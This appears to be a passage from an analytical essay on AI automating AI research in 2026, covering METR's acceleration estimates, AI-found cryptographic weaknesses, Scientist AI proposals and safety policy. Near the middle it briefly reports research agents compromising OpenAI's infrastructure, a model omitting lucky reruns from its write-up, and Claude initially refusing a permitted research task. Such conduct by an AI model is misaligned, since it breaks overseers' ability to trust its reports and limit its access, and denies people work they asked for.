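METR made a more direct attempt to measure the acceleration. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

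In conclusions published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The table gives the estimates from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

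| Estimate | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models on the index | 1.4 times |

The last row could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do. METR doesn't know which explanation is right.

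METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that estimate, if progress doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. If progress became only 1.4 times as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

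Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, says the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that they include the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for predicting whether the loop will continue. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

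A single large jump could explain some of the acceleration. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored far above earlier models, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it may simply have been a bigger model that used more computing power than usual. If so, progress might slow again. Mowshowitz agrees that the scores of public models could fit a single jump, but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well, which would still be a real acceleration, but a smaller one.

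Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each to train, according to the Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). This supports METR's view that better methods mattered more than bigger training runs, although the largest model could be an exception.

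### What Anthropic reported about itself

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. In April it said that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress, and that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". In August it said in its public Risk Report that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this estimate, because newer models scored too high on its most concrete tests to show further improvement.

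METR also read a private version of the August report. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

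Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two, though the difference between 1.97 and two has no scientific significance. AI crosses the threshold when it plausibly makes overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

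METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. This seems to have happened over the following months. Such acceleration could also bring some of the missing skills while AI research still needs people, which would further shorten the gap between the milestones.

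### OpenAI's pretraining record

Evidence from a second company would show whether Anthropic is unusual. On 22 November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. For each small piece of text, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece, and

loss = the average of −log(probability given to the piece that actually came next)

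A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI measured the loss on some of its own code that it had kept out of training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability the model gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

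This doesn't mean OpenAI's research was going seven times as fast. The earlier rate was very low, partly because OpenAI was making progress in other ways. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was a much better model than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, but had about the same loss. Similarly, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o only 127, largely because of reinforcement learning.

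gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an explanation that needs no automated research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, and could then apply two years of accumulated human research and much more computing power all at once. This would produce a sharp fall in the loss, followed by a slower one once OpenAI had caught up.

The timing supports gw. The loss began to fall faster in February, and the work behind a model released then must have happened months earlier. Yet until June, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its researchers worked. AI probably contributed more to later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, whose makers credited OpenAI's coding agent with helping to produce key insights about pretraining. There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI used only a small sample of text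 and changed how its models divide text into pieces, and that Toby Ord worries the sudden bend in the loss curve could be an artefact.

gw's explanation is specific to OpenAI, so another company's record is a useful comparison. Anthropic's chief science officer published one on 4 December: Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 机器之心 reports that it includes three unreleased models, and that the newest, from November, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2. So progress hasn't obviously run out at Anthropic, although one model can't show how much of it is due to AI.

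### Do the gains reach skills that are hard to score?

METR's factor of two is for well-specified tasks, and OpenAI's loss figures are for predicting code. Neither measures whether AI is improving faster at negotiating, managing people or choosing research problems. Automated AI research would bring general AI soon only if its gains extended to skills like these.

There are signs that they do. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Fable 5.2 also passed more than twice as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as Fable 5.1. Those projects include design work that only people could judge reliably.

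Other evidence suggests that progress speeds up mainly where companies concentrate their training. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI's abilities and found none in one of them, an index based on a test called WeirdML. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. If progress hasn't accelerated even in some kinds of programming, there is little reason to assume that better training methods automatically make AI better at childcare or diplomacy.

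Pretraining might spread the gains more widely than reinforcement learning, because it needs no score for each skill. A model that gets better at predicting every kind of text could learn more about negotiation from the same books and emails. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. OpenAI could show whether such breakthroughs help with other skills by publishing its models' loss on conversations, contracts and case notes as well as on its own code.

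The answer also depends on how much of AI research has been automated. If AI has taken over only the engineering, progress on well-specified tasks can double, as it seems to have done at Anthropic, without bringing general AI much closer. But *full* automation includes research judgement, which is hard to score. A company that had trained AI to have that judgement would have a method for learning from slow and unreliable feedback, and thousands of automated researchers to adapt the method to other jobs. General AI in the cognitive sense could then follow within a year or two, even if progress was only a few times faster than before. Skills that AI can learn only with better robots, or from years of work with people, would take longer.

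## What the order means for AI risk

If AI automates research first, people will have to deal with its discoveries for months or years before AI can do most of the other work this requires. This happened on a small scale in 2026 in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them.

### Code-breaking in 2026

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message really comes from its sender. A team that included researchers at Leiden University designed it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signatures now in use. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it wasn't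 an expert in that kind of cryptography and mostly helped with project management. For a small version of HAWK, the expected cost of an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸:

2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million times cheaper

Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to reach their intended security. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody was relying on it yet, and the standards contest exists to find such flaws early, so in this case the institutions were ready.

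They were less ready for the next findings, which concern cryptography already in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had told the US government and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new US "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

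The US government's response was confusing at first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch to the new standards faster. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Two days earlier, Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on some of the *new* cryptography. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin's price plunged, and a US official eventually assured people they didn't need to hoard food. In Britain, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but wouldn't name the algorithms, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption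 threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

Switching takes years. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, give the US deadlines that a presidential order set in June: 2030 or 2031 for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027. A rule from Michele Mosca, who studies quantum computing, shows why even a distant threat can be urgent. Data is at risk if

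years it must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until someone can break the old cryptography

Spies can collect encrypted data now and read it later, which the NSA says adversaries are already doing. If a medical record must stay private for 20 years and the hospital takes four years to switch to post-quantum cryptography, the old cryptography has to hold for 24 years. AI that finds new attacks shortens the time before someone can break the old cryptography, but hardly changes how long records must stay private or how long the switch takes. However, about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

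Some officials wanted the research itself to slow down. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less sure that all three did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

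Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, opposes slowing down. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about *publishing* a discovery but distinguishes it from caution about making one. People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived many attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that others could too. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

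Her argument is strongest when defenders can act on a finding quickly, as HAWK's designers did. If the repair takes years, attackers who steal the discovery could use it first. But a slow repair is also a reason to find the weakness as early as possible, so it is a clearer argument for tighter security than for a pause.

### Discoveries that arrive before the defences

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that lets almost anyone cause a catastrophe, and people can't put it back. AI that automated research would draw balls much faster. Whether this is dangerous depends partly on how fast everything else speeds up. Here is an example with invented numbers:

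| | No AI | AI speeds up research only | AI speeds up research and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until attackers have the discovery | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Years until defences are in place | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Years without protection | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The middle column shows the worry about automating science before general AI arrives. Research AI finds the flaw, but people still have to list every affected machine, replace old hardware and persuade thousands of organisations to act. General AI could do much of that work.

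AI couldn't do all the work of switching quickly. Factories would still have to make the new hardware, and regulators may take just as long to approve a change even if AI does the paperwork. Research AI can also help with defence, by designing better cryptography or finding flaws before anyone uses a system. Much of the work of switching is programming, which AI is already fairly good at.

The argument is stronger for biology. An attacker could release a dangerous virus without testing it on volunteers, whereas a vaccine needs clinical trials. But biology needs more practical skill than mathematics or AI research, so AI will probably automate it later, perhaps when general AI is close. Before then, the greater danger may come from people who do the laboratory work themselves and use AI for the parts they don't understand.

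All of this depends on the length of the gap between automated research and general AI, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task. If the gap is six months or less, society soon gets help with all of those tasks but has almost no time to prepare for general AI.

### Progress out of public view

A company has to sell general AI to earn much from it, and customers then find out what it can do. But an AI that does research is valuable to its owner even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two dangers of keeping such an AI inside the company. An AI with hidden aims could use its access there to influence later AI systems, or the company itself could gain enormous power before governments or voters noticed.

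The cryptography findings show that such secrets can last. VandeHei reports that the companies had been discussing the problem privately with the government since the summer. He also reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

Secrecy protected the public in this case, because publishing the methods would have helped attackers. The government also knew, so the companies weren't acting entirely alone. But voters, rival companies and foreign governments couldn't have known, and outsiders can't easily check secret reviews.

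A company could also keep general AI secret if it feared theft or thought the model unsafe to sell. But it has more incentive to keep an automated researcher secret, because it can benefit from the researcher without selling it, while hiding general AI means giving up most of the revenue. The company still needs customers to pay for its chips, which limits how long it can work only for itself.

### Less warning from the job market

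People notice when machines take their jobs, and politicians notice when voters are angry. Automated research would give a much weaker signal. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts fewer than 50,000 computer and information research scientists, in a labour force of about 170 million. If AI replaced every one of them and none found other work, unemployment would rise by at most

50,000 / 170,000,000 ≈ 0.03 percentage points

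AI research could go from mostly human to fully automated without anyone seeing it in the monthly figures or most people's working lives changing.

There have been other warnings, though. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. Newspapers covered the mathematical results widely. And because the same general models do research and freelance work, some job losses would probably come early anyway. But there is no pressure to act on these warnings. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not harm most voters, and most organisations had years of warning about quantum computers without treating the switch to quantum-safe encryption as urgent.

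### A scientist that knows nothing about people

Automating science before general human-level AI might be safer, partly because research doesn't require the ability to negotiate, persuade or predict how people will react. An AI without these skills should be easier to oversee than one with them.

Evan Hubinger turned this into a proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a "STEM AI" only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't modeling anything else. Without a detailed understanding of people, it would be much less able to deceive them. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant had given another reason to avoid teaching an AI about people. If a system has never learned what people approve of, their approval of its work is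 independent evidence that the work is good, because the system could not have used that knowledge to make the work merely look good to them.

AI hasn't developed this way. The models that solved famous problems in 2026 were trained on vast amounts of human writing, so they learned psychology as well as number theory. A company that wanted to build a STEM AI would have to exclude most of that text and would probably fall behind its competitors. Drexler's model of many specialised services faced the same problem.

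An AI's ignorance of people also does nothing to prevent misuse. Finding the attack on HAWK took mathematics and computing, not an understanding of people. A perfect STEM AI would pose no risk of manipulating people, but it would still be very useful to someone who wanted to break codes or design a poison.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and colleagues propose removing the goals instead. Their *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025) describes a system that explains the world without trying to change it. It has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Neither settles on a single theory. They keep many and weight each by how credible it is:

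chance of harm = the sum, over all theories, of (credibility of the theory × chance of harm if it is true)

Suppose a theory with 95% credibility implies that a chemical experiment is harmless, while a rival theory with 5% credibility implies a 40% chance of toxic gas. The overall chance of toxic gas is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%. A system that relied only on the more credible theory would report no risk. Bengio and colleagues want to use such estimates to help scientists and to serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action whenever the chance of harm is above a set limit.

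A capable AI researcher seems able to do a single step of research without having goals or plans. For example, it can answer "Which experiment would best distinguish these two theories?" without aiming to get the experiment done. But automated science means doing all the steps. If a program sends each suggestion to a robot laboratory and feeds the result back in, the combined system chooses actions in pursuit of an aim, even if the part that answers questions has no goals. Keeping a person in the loop avoids this, but then people are still doing some of the research.

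Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competing developers have a reason to build systems that choose their own data, calculations and experiments, because these will usually learn faster than systems that wait for instructions. Developers have so far built such systems, and teams of agents produced many of the results of 2026, including the attack on HAWK.

Not all of those agents look very ambitious. Anthropic also asked Claude to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. At first Claude refused, writing that no improvement was possible. Most of the researcher's few messages told it to aim higher and not to settle for something easy. So a model can be good at research without having much drive, and people may have to push it. But companies will presumably train models to need less encouragement. Some research agents already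 misbehave without being master manipulators. Agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, and in Epoch AI's test of invention, GPT-5.6 Sol left its lucky reruns out of its write-up.

Bengio's proposal is therefore more convincing as a guardrail and an adviser than as a way to automate science completely. If most companies build agents anyway, automating science first won't be safer by default.

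### Automating safety research

Whoever automates AI research could also automate AI safety research. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI's plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher within four years. The company dissolved the Superalignment team less than a year later, but the idea has survived. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can improve safety enormously but can't yet overpower people. Automating research early could lengthen that period if the first automated researchers lack other dangerous skills.

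By the same arithmetic as in the urn example, if AI makes capability research five times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, its help could leave people worse off. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) treats evaluating alignment research as one of the main obstacles to automating it. People can easily judge research that improves a measured score, and they can usually judge ordinary experiments, but they often disagree for years about conceptual work.

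Anthropic's two main cryptographic results show how much the difficulty of checking can vary. Its researchers could confirm that the HAWK attack worked by running it, but the improved attack on weakened AES required far too much computation to run. Claude found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right, which is about eight weeks of human work. Experts in the field would have been faster.

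Much safety research resembles the second case or is worse. Researchers can secretly train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether a new technique finds it, which is a fair test. But no test can show that a model will never deceive anyone in situations it hasn't met. The AI doing the research may also have the fault that the research is meant to detect. Automated safety research would still be valuable, especially for building tests and finding bugs, but companies would have to spend some of the time it saves on checking, and competition discourages that.

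### If ordinary work comes first

AI could take over most ordinary work while people still direct research, as Erdil and Barnett expect. That order has its own dangers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could slowly lose influence without any AI rebelling. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need their labour, taxes and cooperation. That reason would weaken if AI supplied these instead. Reversing the change would be hard, because a company that went back to human staff would lose to its competitors. If general human-level AI came before automated science, widespread job losses would also come before the medicines and cheap energy that automated science might bring.

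General AI in the workplace would also need skills that a STEM AI would lack, such as selling, managing and persuading, and it would have access to hospitals, banks and power grids. If research were then automated, much more capable models could take over all of those jobs immediately. If science were automated first, a dangerous new model would have immediate access to far fewer jobs and systems.

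On the other hand, AI would improve more slowly while people still did the research. Voters would see the change, regulators would get experience with many small accidents, and people would have time to fix problems. This order looks somewhat safer when it comes to losing control of AI, mostly because of the extra time, but it looks worse for the risk that ordinary people lose their bargaining power.

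### Policies and the order they assume

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with another project if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI. The pledge therefore uses AGI as the milestone. If AI research is automated first, the race could be nearly over before the pledge applies.

The companies' later safety policies can take effect before AI reaches general human-level ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the "critical" level for self-improvement as either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI said it would halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets a level at which AI can replace any team of Google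 researchers working on AI algorithms, at about the same cost. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. These policies don't depend on science being automated first, but they are most useful if it is. Anthropic's should apply earliest, since AI can double the pace while people still choose the experiments.

A threshold only helps if crossing it changes what the company does. In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the critical level for *cybersecurity*, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI said it would soon release the model broadly anyway, with the strongest abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

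The NSA is considering AI rules for a single science, cryptography. According to Reuters, the options include requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, giving the agency a first look at any significant finding, and limiting what customers can do with commercial models. Such rules make sense if narrow scientific ability can be dangerous long before AI is general. They would be hard to confine to cryptography, because a model that is good at number theory is likely to be good at breaking codes too. In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of many encryption programs and failed.

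Congress had passed none of the main proposals on advanced AI by early December. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and to pause advanced development. The bill would apply whether science is automated before or after general AI arrives. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The usefulness of that ban does depend on the order. It would help most if automated AI research came first and led to the other advances, but it would not stop general AI from arriving through ordinary human research.

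Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as self-improvement. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so a ban on any AI that helps build better AI would outlaw how they work now. A ban on full automation alone might not take effect until the dangerous acceleration had started. A limit on the pace of progress would avoid this problem, but regulators would need measurements that even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, found hard to interpret.

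Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes other approaches. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This suits dangers that come from released models, but it might not cover an automated researcher that the company never releases. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act is better suited to a world where science is automated first, because it would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, nine months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.
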